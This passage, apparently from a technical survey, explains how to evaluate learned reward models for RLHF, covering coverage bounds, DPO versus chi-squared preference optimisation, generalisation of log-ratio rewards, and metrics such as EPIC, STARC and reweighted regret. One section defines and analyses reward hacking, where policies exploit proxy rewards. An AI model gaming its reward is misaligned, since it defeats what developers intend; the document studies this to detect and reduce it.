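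The coefficient limits how much worse a reward model can be on a new policy's responses than on the data. Let ε be the root-mean-square error in the learned reward gaps for pairs from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues prove that, for pairs with one response from π and one from the reference policy, the average error is at most on the order of ε√C(π). If the coefficient is 1,000, a reward model with a typical error of 0.1 on pairs from the reference policy could, in the worst case, have an error of about 3 on these mixed pairs. A reward model that generalises well will do much better, but data from the reference policy can't guarantee this.

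Training methods differ in which policies the data must cover. Some have guarantees that depend only on how well the data covers the good policy they are trying to match, a condition theorists call single-policy concentrability. Others need the data to cover every policy that training might choose, since an uncovered policy could have a falsely high learned reward. This second requirement is much stronger, and it cannot be met for a language model, because some possible policies always produce text that nobody has ever sampled. Huang and colleagues argue that DPO and ordinary KL-regularised RLHF have the second requirement.

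Hong and colleagues cite a related finding by Tang and colleagues that, when the pairs come from the reference policy, a pairwise loss stops tracking the RLHF objective once the trained policy has moved far enough from it.

### Why the KL penalty is a weak safeguard

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty grows too slowly to prevent this. The penalty on a response grows with the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, whereas the possible error in the learned reward depends on the ratio itself.

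One proposal is to add a penalty based on the chi-squared (Pearson) divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios much more heavily than the KL divergence does. If rewards range from 0 to R, a policy that is optimal under the KL penalty alone can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about exp(R/β). With the added penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit falls from about 22,000 to about 11.

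Their main example has four responses and n preference pairs:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Common and bad | the rest | 0 | 0 |

There is a fair chance that the data contains neither rare response. The true and learned rewards then fit the labels equally well, so the learner may pick the wrong reward. No method can be expected to find the rare good response, but a cautious method should at least do about as well as always giving the safe response.

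When n = 1,000 and β = 0.072, the KL-regularised policy gives the rare bad response half the time, although the reference policy gives it only once in 2,000 draws. With the chi-squared penalty added at the same β, the policy gives the bad response 0.4% of the time and the safe response 99% of the time.

The four-response example doesn't prove that the KL penalty fails at every β. Doubling β to 0.145 makes the KL-regularised policy give the safe response 94% of the time, and its reward is then only 0.03 lower than if it always gave that response. Huang and colleagues need a more complex construction to show that for some problems no value of β works.

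Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) implements the idea offline by changing one line of DPO. It replaces log(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). For the optimal χPO policy, β times this sum, rather than the log-ratio reward, is linear in the true reward with slope 1.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on summarising Reddit posts, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the win rates are averages over three runs.

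| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the standard setting, with β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is not significant. DPO gets worse with longer training and collapses at the smaller β, as one would expect if exp(δ/β) is magnifying errors. But the same β gives χPO a stronger total penalty, and its policies stayed closer to the reference policy. The results therefore show that χPO is less sensitive to a badly chosen β, but not that it beats DPO when both policies are equally far from the reference policy.

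A factor of exp(2R) also weakens χPO's theoretical guarantee. This factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model and is about 400 for rewards between 0 and 3. The best β depends on quantities that nobody can observe. χPO is guaranteed to compete only with policies that the data cover, so it deals with poor coverage by avoiding unfamiliar responses, including good ones.

### Log-ratio rewards on unfamiliar responses

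Coverage bounds give the worst-case error, so experiments are needed to measure how well rewards generalise in practice. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares the log-ratio rewards of DPO policies with explicit reward models trained on the same preference data. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on test data like the training data, and in over 90% on other datasets. Across five such settings, the log-ratio reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by at most 7%.

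Some of these tests changed only the responses. Lin and colleagues kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had two Llama 3 8B models write new answers, one from before further preference training and one from after. The responses a reward model scores shift in a similar way when the policy changes. The log-ratio reward was again less accurate than the explicit one.

They also used each reward to label new responses for further rounds of training, starting from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with DPO. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the log-ratio reward. So even a few points of accuracy on new responses may matter, though this comparison involved only one small model.

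Razin and colleagues found a much more extreme failure in a controlled experiment. Their prompts asked whether the model agrees with a statement. The four chosen responses expressed agreement, and the four rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both kinds of reward learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases of these responses, the explicit reward models stayed at 100% accuracy, but the log-ratio rewards fell to about 2%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so training had led the log-ratio rewards to rank nearly all the paraphrased pairs in the wrong order.

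Their analysis of a single training step, which assumes that the network's internal representations stay fixed, explains how this can happen. An explicit model's score for a new response rises if that response's representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. For a log-ratio reward, the similarity at each pair of token positions is also multiplied by a coefficient that is positive when the two tokens are the same and can be negative when they differ. A paraphrase that shares few words with the chosen response can therefore lose reward *because* it has a similar meaning.

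Razin and colleagues also prove a result for one-token responses, again with fixed representations. If two tokens never appear as responses in the training data, the gap between their log-ratio rewards stays at its initial value of zero throughout training, whatever the true gap. The slope on these responses is thus 0 instead of 1, even if the model fits the training pairs perfectly.

The effect is usually milder in practice because real responses have many tokens and training changes the representations. In the larger experiments, explicit reward models also lost accuracy on paraphrased and translated answers. All these studies measure only how responses are ranked, but low accuracy is enough to rule out a slope of 1.

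### A correlation that breaks under optimisation

A reward can also fail because it measures something slightly different from what the developer wants. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of other cars. The true reward is short commuting times, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in normal traffic. But a policy trained on average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so cars on the motorway drive fast while the others wait indefinitely.

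They define reward hacking in two steps:

1. A reward is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy. In RLHF, the base policy is the reference policy.
2. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy.

The first step excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second sets a threshold so that a merely mediocre policy doesn't count as hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) had proposed a stricter standard, under which a proxy is unhackable only if increasing its expected value never decreases the expected true reward. The paper proved that almost no useful proxy meets this standard when all stochastic policies are possible. Later work has adopted the weaker definition.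 *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to prove that its corrected rewards are not hackable, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same assumption of a known correlation under the reference policy.

In the toy case with *e* scored at 6, the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.99 over responses from the reference policy, but −0.93 over responses from the policy trained at β = 0.5. That training lowers the average true reward from 1.50 to 1.19, so this is reward hacking, even with a KL penalty. Training with the same reward model at β = 1 raises the average true reward to 2.37.

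Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound that relates the correlation to coverage. Let ρ be the correlation under the reference policy, and measure each reward's gain over the reference policy in units of its standard deviation there. For a single response to a prompt, the bound is

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)(C(π) − 1)))

At β = 0.5, the toy policy has a coverage coefficient of about 340, nearly all of it due to *e*. The bound then allows the true reward to fall by 0.31, and the actual drop is also 0.31, so a correlation of 0.99 doesn't prevent a loss when the policy moves this far.

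They tested the idea with online reinforcement learning on a language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The last two figures are medians of five runs, with standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.07, so the experiment strongly supports using a penalty but shows little difference between the two kinds.

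### What a test set should contain

These results suggest collecting responses to each test prompt from several sources:

| Source of responses | What an error on them would mean |
|---|---|
| The reference policy, sampled at random | The reward is wrong on ordinary responses, which matters most at large β |
| The trained policy, at the β the developer will use | The reward is wrong where the policy has ended up |
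| The highest-scoring of many reference samples | The reward overestimates rare responses, which a policy may later exploit |
| A stronger model or expert writers | The reward undervalues good answers that the data lack |
| Paraphrases of responses already in the test | The reward depends on wording, a particular risk with log-ratio rewards |
| Other prompts (mismatched responses) | The reward is not low enough for obviously bad text |

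The test needs only a small share of mismatched responses, because the reward model's errors on them usually matter only if training has made those responses much more likely.

Samples from the reference policy can't replace samples from the trained one. In principle, an evaluator could reweight them by π/π_ref, but the effective sample size is then roughly the number of samples divided by the coverage coefficient. For the toy policy at β = 0.5, a thousand reference samples are equivalent to about three from the trained policy. If the trained policy doesn't exist yet, selecting the highest-scoring responses from many reference samples is a partial substitute. A response with probability 0.001 needs about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of appearing, but the reward model can score them all, so people need to judge only the top few.

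The test should also compare responses from different sources to the same prompt. A reward model could get every gap right within the reference policy's responses and within the trained policy's, yet score all of the trained policy's responses 5 points too high. Only comparisons between the two groups would reveal this. Evaluators should report errors separately for each source, because one badly overestimated response among a thousand ordinary ones barely changes a pooled average.

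## Metrics that compare a learned reward with a known one

When an evaluator can compute the true reward, as when a sentiment classifier or a stronger model's score stands in for it, the obvious way to test a learned reward is to train a policy on it and grade the policy's responses with the true reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) calls this the rollout method and describes two weaknesses besides the computation it requires. Poor results may be due to the training algorithm rather than the learned reward, and even if the policy does well, the learned reward may be wrong about responses that policy never gives. Comparing the two rewards directly avoids both problems, but the evaluator then has to choose which kinds of disagreement to count.

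### Four metrics within a prompt

Take several responses to one prompt and score each with both the true reward r and the learned reward r̂.

Kendall's rank correlation is the share of response pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties it equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so it gives the same information as ranking accuracy. Spearman's rank correlation is the correlation between the ranks of the two rewards, so it penalises a response more the further it is from its correct rank. Both equal 1 for the shifted, doubled and squashed models. The swapped model gets 0.67 on Kendall's and 0.80 on Spearman's.

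Pearson correlation uses the rewards themselves:

ρ = covariance of r and r̂ / (standard deviation of r × standard deviation of r̂)

Pearson correlation equals 1 when the points lie on a straight line with positive slope, so the shifted and doubled models both get 1. The squashed model gets 0.81 and the swapped model 0.94, making this the first metric so far to rank the squashed model last. Pearson correlation detects curvature but not differences in scale, because it divides by the standard deviations.

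When a prompt has only two responses, Pearson correlation is always 1 or −1, so it provides no more information than ranking accuracy. With four responses, as in Hong and colleagues' comparison of DPO and EPA, the correlation for any one prompt is still noisy. It is undefined when all the true rewards are equal, as happens on a mathematics prompt when every sampled answer is wrong.

The regression slope of the learned reward on the true reward supplies the missing scale:

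slope = covariance of r and r̂ / variance of r

The slope from regressing the learned reward on the true one is 1 for the shifted model and 2 for the doubled model. It is 0.91 for both the squashed and the swapped models, although the squashed model has fifteen times the regret of the swapped one. A slope near 1 means only that the errors have little linear trend, and large errors can still cancel. Regressing the true reward on the learned one gives slopes of 0.72 for the squashed model and 0.97 for the swapped one, but it would not separate every such pair.

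Noise in the stand-in for the true reward also lowers the slope. If a judge's random error has the same variance as the true reward, the slope halves even for a perfect reward model. An evaluator can estimate this noise by having the judge score the same responses twice.

### Why pooling prompts misleads

A single correlation between the learned and known rewards, computed over the responses to all prompts together, can take almost any value.

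Suppose two prompts both have the toy responses with rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0. The learned reward is exact on the first prompt and 5 too high for every response on the second. The offset doesn't affect the policy, and the correlation within each prompt is 1, but pooling the two prompts lowers it to 0.41.

The opposite error, a high correlation for a bad reward model, is more dangerous. Suppose instead that the second prompt is easier, with true rewards of 13, 12, 11 and 10, and that the reward model reverses the order within each prompt, giving 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the first and 10, 11, 12 and 13 on the second. Every comparison that matters to the policy is wrong, yet the pooled correlation is 0.90 because the reward model gives higher scores on the easier prompt.

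Gleave and colleagues show that when episodes start from random states, adding offsets that depend on the starting state can push the correlation between two rewards' episode totals arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 without changing the optimal policies. For a language model, the starting state is the prompt. Adding the same large offsets to both rewards pushes the correlation towards 1, and adding opposite offsets pushes it towards −1. In one of their control tasks, two equivalent rewards had a distance of 0.56 by a measure based on this correlation, where 0 means perfect correlation and 1 means perfect anticorrelation.

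One remedy is to compute the correlation for each prompt and average the results. Another is to subtract each prompt's mean from both rewards and then pool. They give different results when the slope varies between prompts. In the earlier example of a reward that doubles every gap on one prompt and halves every gap on another, each prompt has a correlation of 1, so the average is 1, but the pooled correlation after centring is 0.86. The pooled correlation is more informative because no single β makes that reward model optimal on both prompts.

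### The residual with the slope fixed at 1

Slope-1 linearity allows one free constant per prompt and nothing else. This suggests fitting the line r̂ = r + C(x) and measuring what is left over. Let δ = r̂ − r be the residual. The constant that minimises the average squared error is the mean of δ, so the remaining error is the variance of δ:

Var(δ) = average of (δ − mean of δ)²

Hong and colleagues' squared error around the slope-1 line is the same quantity, summed over the responses rather than averaged. The averaged version also equals half the average squared error in the reward gap between two randomly drawn responses. The constant cancels in the gap, so two responses per prompt are enough if there are many prompts.

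The variance combines two kinds of failure:

Var(δ) = (slope − 1)² × Var(r) + scatter around the best-fitting line

Under the uniform reference policy, Var(r) is 1.25. The residual variance is 1.25 for the doubled model, all from the first term. It is 0.56 for the squashed model and 0.15 for the swapped model, and the first term contributes only 0.01 in each case. Residual variance therefore detects errors of scale, curvature and order, and is zero only when the condition holds on the responses tested.

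Residual variance is in squared units of reward, so a figure of 0.56 means little without β.

### From residual variance to regret

For small errors, residual variance converts directly into regret. The earlier formula gave regret as the average of δ under the trained policy, minus β times the logarithm of the average of exp(δ/β) under the optimal policy. Expanding both terms for small δ/β gives:

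1. The logarithmic term is about the mean of δ under π\* plus Var(δ)/(2β), where the variance is also under π\*.
2. The trained policy multiplies π\* by exp(δ/β) and so favours responses with high δ. This raises the mean of δ by about Var(δ)/β.
3. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

regret ≈ Var(δ) / (2β), with the variance taken under π\*

The variance has to be taken under the optimal policy because errors matter more on responses that a good policy gives often. Suppose one model swaps the scores of *a* and *b*, and another swaps those of *c* and *d*. Under the uniform reference policy, the two models are identical on every metric so far, with Spearman's and Pearson's correlations both 0.8, a slope of 0.8 and a residual variance of 0.5. Their regrets at β = 1 are 0.407 and 0.055, respectively. The approximation, with its variance taken under π\*, gives 0.358 and 0.058.

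The same reweighting also changes correlation. Under π\*, the Pearson correlation falls from 0.81 to 0.67 for the squashed model and rises from 0.94 to 0.98 for the swapped model.

The table collects the values for the four candidates at β = 1.

| Metric | Shifted | Doubled | Squashed | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Spearman | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Pearson | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
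| Slope | 1 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Residual variance, reference policy | 0 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Var(δ)/(2β), optimal policy | 0 | 0.308 | 0.169 | 0.019 |
| Var(δ)/(2β), trained policy | 0 | 0.088 | 0.270 | 0.016 |
| Exact regret | 0 | 0.140 | 0.245 | 0.016 |

The approximation works well for the swapped model (0.019 against an exact 0.016), whose errors are small and fall on unlikely responses. For the doubled model it gives 0.308, more than twice the exact 0.140. For the squashed model it gives 0.169, which is too low, and it puts the doubled and squashed models in the wrong order.

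This happens because the variance changes as the policy moves from π\* to the trained policy. The exact regret is an average of Var(δ)/(2β), weighted toward the trained policy, over the policies in between, which are proportional to π\* exp(sδ/β) for s from 0 to 1. Training on the doubled reward concentrates the policy on *a*, so the variance of the residual keeps falling. Training on the squashed reward gives more probability to *b* and *c*, whose residuals of 0.9 and 1.8 differ from those of *a* and *d*.

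Computing the variance under both policies is a practical way to check the approximation. The approximation is probably good if the two variances are close, as they are for the swapped model, but only a rough guide if they differ by a factor of two or more.

The approximation fails completely when the learned reward overestimates a rare response. Suppose the rare fifth response *e* from the earlier example has a learned reward of 6 instead of 0. At β = 1, the optimal policy almost never gives *e*, so the approximation gives a regret of 0.002, about a hundredth of the exact 0.245. Under the trained policy, the same formula gives 0.84.

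### Estimating regret by reweighting

An evaluator who has both rewards does not need an approximation. The optimal policy for any reward is a reweighted reference policy, so the evaluator can represent it by weighting samples from the reference policy correctly, a method called importance sampling.

Draw n responses to a prompt from the reference policy and compute two sets of weights:

wᵢ = exp(r̂ᵢ/β) / sum of exp(r̂ⱼ/β)

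vᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) / sum of exp(rⱼ/β)

The weights w represent the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, and v the policy that is optimal for the true reward. The regret identity, β KL(π ‖ π\*), then becomes

estimated regret = β × sum of wᵢ log(wᵢ / vᵢ)

If the sample contains each toy response once, this gives the exact regrets in the table. The estimate is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the learned reward equals the true reward plus a constant on the sample. Adding a constant to either reward doesn't change the estimate, because the constant cancels within each set of weights. The evaluator averages the estimate over prompts and can recompute it for any β from the same responses.

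Kaufmann and colleagues object that evaluating policies from old data mixes errors in reward learning with errors in policy learning. For an explicit reward model, this estimate avoids that problem by assuming that training reaches the exact optimum. A real training run may do better or worse.

However, the reference policy may rarely generate the responses that carry most of the weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that roughly exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient, up to a factor that depends on how much the log-ratio varies between responses. Here KL is the divergence of the target policy from the sampling policy. The result applies to weights normalised over the sample, like those above, as well as to exact ones.

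For the optimal toy policy, with a KL divergence of 0.44, the rule gives about two samples. For text, the number quickly becomes unmanageable. If a policy's log-ratio averages 0.05 per token over 200-token responses, its KL divergence is 10 and the rule gives about 22,000 samples per prompt. At 0.1 per token, it gives nearly 500 million. Direct reweighting is therefore practical only for policies close to the reference policy, which usually means a large β.

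Older rules use the variance of the weights, which gives the coverage coefficient C(π) instead of exp(KL). *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates this coefficient to the sufficient and necessary sample sizes for estimating the average of a bounded quantity. The coefficient is never smaller than exp(KL), and *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large, because a few very large weights dominate a variance but affect an average logarithm much less. Chatterjee and Diaconis conclude that rules based on variance often give sample sizes far larger than good performance requires.

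The smaller figure can be too low for a reward model with a rare exploit, though. When the learned reward of *e* is 6 and β = 0.5, the trained policy has a KL divergence of 3.7, so exp(KL) is about 42, far below its coverage coefficient of about 340. A sample of 42 has a 96% chance of missing *e*. The estimated regret would then be zero, because the learned reward is exact on the other four responses, while the true regret is 3.06. The rule's extra factor matters here because the log-ratio differs greatly between *e* and the other responses.

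Worse, such a sample looks fine, because its weights vary little and the standard error is therefore small. For this kind of reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using the variance observed in the sample to judge convergence.

A log-ratio reward allows a better check. For a DPO policy, exp(r̂/β) is π/π_ref, whose average over the reference policy is exactly 1. In a sample without *e*, the average would be about 0.42, so the evaluator would know that 58% of the policy's probability lies on responses the sample doesn't contain. Chatterjee and Diaconis use this average to prove that too small a sample fails. An explicit reward model doesn't allow this check, because nobody knows what the average of exp(r̂/β) should be.

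### Ways to reduce the variance

If the trained policy exists, the evaluator can sample from it and estimate its value as the unweighted average of r − β log(π/π_ref) over its responses. Computing the regret also requires the best attainable value, β log Z(x), which still has to be estimated by reweighting. But that term is the same for every policy, so when a developer compares two policies trained for the same objective, the one with the higher value has the lower regret.

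The weights are easier to handle for best-of-n selection. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the probability ratio depends only on where a response ranks among reference samples. If the response outscores a share F of them, the ratio is about n × Fⁿ⁻¹, which never exceeds n. An evaluator can estimate F by sampling, even from a commercial model that doesn't report response probabilities.

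They also reduce the noise with a doubly robust estimator. A second model predicts the true reward of every sampled response, and the weights only correct that model's errors on responses whose true reward is known. The noise then depends on the size of those errors instead of the size of the rewards. The same estimator would work for the KL-regularised policy, although its weights have no comparable limit.

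Their results on GSM8K show why the true reward is needed. A reward model selected one answer from up to 512 stored responses to each of 1,319 test problems. As the number of candidates grew, the reward model's score for the selected answer kept rising, but the share of correct answers could peak and then fall.

### EPIC

Before RLHF for language models became common, Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance between reward functions called the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a positive scale factor and potential shaping. Shaping assigns a number, called a potential, to each state and adds to the reward for each step the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. Over an episode, these terms cancel except at the start and end, so shaping does not change which policies are optimal.

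EPIC has two steps:

1. Replace each reward by a canonical version, from which averages over states and actions have removed any shaping.
2. Compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards, and convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

When a whole response is one action and nothing follows it, the potential of the prompt is an offset C(x). With the discount set to zero, EPIC's first step subtracts the average reward for each prompt. EPIC is then the Pearson distance after centring, the same calculation that corrected the pooled correlation. For the toy case it is 0 for the shifted and doubled models, 0.31 for the squashed model and 0.18 for the swapped one. EPIC similarly reduces to the plain Pearson distance in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement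 Learning* (2023), because the rewards there depend only on the state that an action leads to.

EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so a learned reward's distance from the true reward can be bounded even when it is compared only with a stand-in, such as a judge that imitates human judgments. Suppose the stand-in has a correlation of 0.95 with the true reward, which is a distance of 0.16. A learned reward that has a correlation of 0.81 with the stand-in, a distance of 0.31, is then at most 0.47 from the true reward, which means a correlation of at least 0.56. Its correlation with the true reward could therefore be much weaker than its correlation with the stand-in.

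Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC limits how much true reward is lost by optimising the learned reward. With no discounting to account for, the limit is

16 × K × size of the true reward × EPIC distance

where K is the largest factor by which either optimal policy makes a response more likely than the test distribution does. The limit goes to zero with the distance, but it is very loose. For the squashed model, K is 4 and the root-mean-square true reward is 1.87, which gives a limit of 37. No policy in the toy case can lose more than 3, and the policy in question loses nothing, since without a KL penalty it always answers *a*.

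The experiments are more encouraging. Gleave and colleagues compared learned rewards in a maze task where the true reward was known. All distances in the table use transitions from a policy that moves at random. The return is the true reward earned by policies trained from scratch, averaged over nine runs.

| Reward used in training | EPIC distance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | under 0.001 | −5.2 |
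| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial imitation, states only | 0.572 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial imitation, states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | −30.4 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with a lower distance have a higher return, but four rewards are too few to show more than that the metric separates good rewards from bad ones. The last row is a reward that Gleave and colleagues built to make the metric fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one location, the mirage, which a random policy rarely visits and where the reward is higher than at the real goal. The mirage corresponds to response *e*. This reward has the second-lowest distance in the table and nearly the worst return. Its distance is 0.00005 when measured on transitions from an expert policy and 0.397 on a mixture of random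 and expert behaviour.

### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) generalises EPIC into a family of metrics. Each metric removes the differences between two rewards that don't affect how they order policies, divides each result by a measure of its size, and takes the distance between them. The main addition is that these metrics also ignore how reward is divided among an action's possible next states, as long as the expected reward stays the same. EPIC can treat rewards that differ only in this way as not equivalent.

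STARC metrics have two guarantees, which Skalse and colleagues call soundness and completeness. Soundness means that a small distance between the learned and known rewards limits the worst-case loss of known reward. Completeness means that a large distance implies a substantial loss is possible for some pair of policies. Both guarantees cover any change of policy that does not lower the learned reward, rather than only full optimisation, and express the loss as a share of the gap in known reward between the best and worst policies. The distance is therefore zero if and only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

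The squashed model shows why ranking every *response* correctly is not enough for that. A policy that answers *a* 93% of the time and *d* otherwise has the same expected squashed reward, 2.8, as a policy that always answers *c*. Moving from the first to the second lowers the expected true reward from 2.8 to 1, a loss of 1.8 out of a possible 3. For the swapped model, the worst such move loses 1.08. With the ordinary Euclidean distance, the STARC distances are 0.62 for the squashed model and 0.35 for the swapped model, in about the same ratio as the losses.

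These distances are exactly twice the EPIC values. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete by their definitions, but their objections rest on transitions between states, which a single response doesn't have, so the choice between the two metrics matters little here. The choice matters more in control tasks. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC metric and 0.778 for EPIC, and a different norm raised the STARC correlation to 0.873.

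Estimates from samples can also be badly biased. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance is zero. They think the cause is that noise always adds to a sum of absolute differences. The estimates still put the rewards in the expected order, so they could be used to rank candidates but not as absolute figures.

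### Why both distances ignore scale

EPIC and STARC are designed for policies that maximise reward alone. For such policies, doubling the reward doubles every policy's value and leaves their order unchanged, so a distance should not penalise it. The RLHF objective also subtracts β times a KL divergence, which does not double with the reward, so doubling the reward can change which policy is best. Both metrics give the doubled model a distance of zero, although its regret at β = 1 is 0.140.

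*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues which changes to a reward leave each object computed from it unchanged. A metric should ignore those changes and no others. For KL-regularised optimisation at a given β, the only such change is the offset C(x). If an evaluator centres both rewards within each prompt but doesn't divide them by their size, the Euclidean version of the distance becomes the square root of the residual variance.

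Ignoring scale is right if the developer will tune β to the reward model, but the scale factor must still be the same for all prompts. Both metrics detect differences between prompts because they divide by one overall size rather than a separate one for each prompt. For example, the reward that doubles gaps on one prompt and halves them on the other has an EPIC distance of 0.27.

### Choosing among the metrics

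The table shows which failures each metric detects when the test responses come from the reference policy.

| Metric | Wrong order | Curved relation | Same wrong slope on all prompts | Slope varies between prompts | Rare response scored far too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, averaged over prompts | Yes | No | No | No | Barely |
| Pearson, averaged over prompts | Yes | Yes | No | No | Barely |
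| Pearson after centring, EPIC, STARC | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Barely |
| Slope for each prompt | Unreliably | Unreliably | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Residual variance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Reweighted regret | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the sample contains it |

Reweighted regret is the only one that measures what the objective loses, but it gives no hint of the cause and is the first to become unreliable as β falls. A reasonable procedure uses the others to diagnose the problem and to check the estimate:

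1. Fix β, and state the unit of the true reward that goes with it.
2. Score several responses to each prompt with both rewards, including some from the trained policy if it exists, and keep the sources separate.
3. Centre both rewards within each prompt and plot one against the other. A bend or a few distant points are easier to see than to infer from a coefficient.
4. Compute the slope for each prompt. If the slopes are similar but differ from 1, multiply β by their common value for training and divide the learned reward by the same value for the remaining steps. If they vary widely, no change to β will fix the reward model.
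5. Compute Var(δ)/(2β) under the optimal policy and under the trained one, using weights or direct samples.
6. Estimate the regret by reweighting, and compare n with exp(KL). For a log-ratio reward, also check that the average of π/π_ref is close to 1.
7. If the sample is too small for that, compare policies by their values on their own responses, and have the highest-scoring reference samples checked individually for overestimates.

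## Testing the relation with preference labels only

Outside experiments, developers usually have only preference labels for testing a reward model. With enough labels, they can still infer the size of the reward gaps.

### Repeated labels on one pair

If many people compare the same two responses and a share p of them chooses the first, the Bradley-Terry model gives the reward gap directly:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log(p / (1 − p))

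A share of 73% again means a gap of 1. With n labels and a share p, the standard error of the measured gap is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). If 73 of 100 people choose *a* over *b*, the standard error is 0.23 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.44. This interval excludes the gaps of both the doubled model (2) and the squashed model (0.1), so we can reject both.

Estimating a wide gap takes far more labels, because nearly everyone chooses the same response and the estimate depends on the few who choose the other. A standard error of 0.1 takes about 510 labels for a gap of 1, 2,200 for a gap of 3 and 15,000 for a gap of 5. The precision a developer needs also depends on β. An error of 0.1 in a gap multiplies the policy's odds by 1.1 at β = 1, but by 22,000 at β = 0.01. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 for a gap of 1 would take about 51,000 labels on *a* and *b* alone.

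The evaluator needs the individual votes because combining or filtering them exaggerates the reward gap. A majority vote of three people turns a 73% preference into 82%, which makes a gap of 1 look like 1.53. Keeping only the pairs on which all five people agree multiplies the apparent gap by five.

### Log loss

Few datasets have hundreds of labels on any pair. With one label on each of many pairs, an evaluator can still compute the log loss, which is the Bradley-Terry training loss applied to labels not used to train the reward model. On *a* and *b*, the true reward has an expected loss of 0.582, the minimum possible. The doubled reward has a loss of 0.665 and the squashed one 0.671, although all three rank *a* above *b*. Giving *a* and *b* equal rewards would result in a loss of 0.693, so on this pair the squashed model is barely better than no reward model.

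The table gives the share of labellers who choose the better response in each pair, and the share that each reward model predicts. The shifted model predicts the same shares as the true reward.

| Pair | True reward (actual share) | Doubled | Squashed | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 73% | 88% | 52% | 73% |
| *b* over *c* | 73% | 88% | 52% | 83% |
| *c* over *d* | 73% | 88% | 94% | 48% |
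| *a* over *c* | 88% | 98% | 55% | 93% |
| *b* over *d* | 88% | 98% | 95% | 82% |
| *a* over *d* | 95% | 99.8% | 95% | 92% |
| Average log loss | 0.445 | 0.545 | 0.561 | 0.479 |

The average loss ranks the candidates in the same order as their regret at β = 1, but this is partly luck. Swapping the scores of *a* and *b* gives the same loss as swapping those of *c* and *d*, 0.559, yet causes seven times the regret.

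The logarithm is essential because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, maximising the average probability of the labels is not the same as maximising their average log-probability. On *a* and *b*, the doubled model gives the observed label an average probability of 0.68, while the true reward gives it 0.61. An infinite gap would give the highest average, 0.73.

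A log loss is hard to interpret alone, because its minimum depends on how noisy the labels are. A developer who saw 0.479 for the swapped model would not know that the minimum was 0.445. The loss also doesn't show the direction of an error. The doubled and squashed models have nearly the same loss on *a* and *b*, though the doubled model's gap is too wide and the squashed model's is too narrow.

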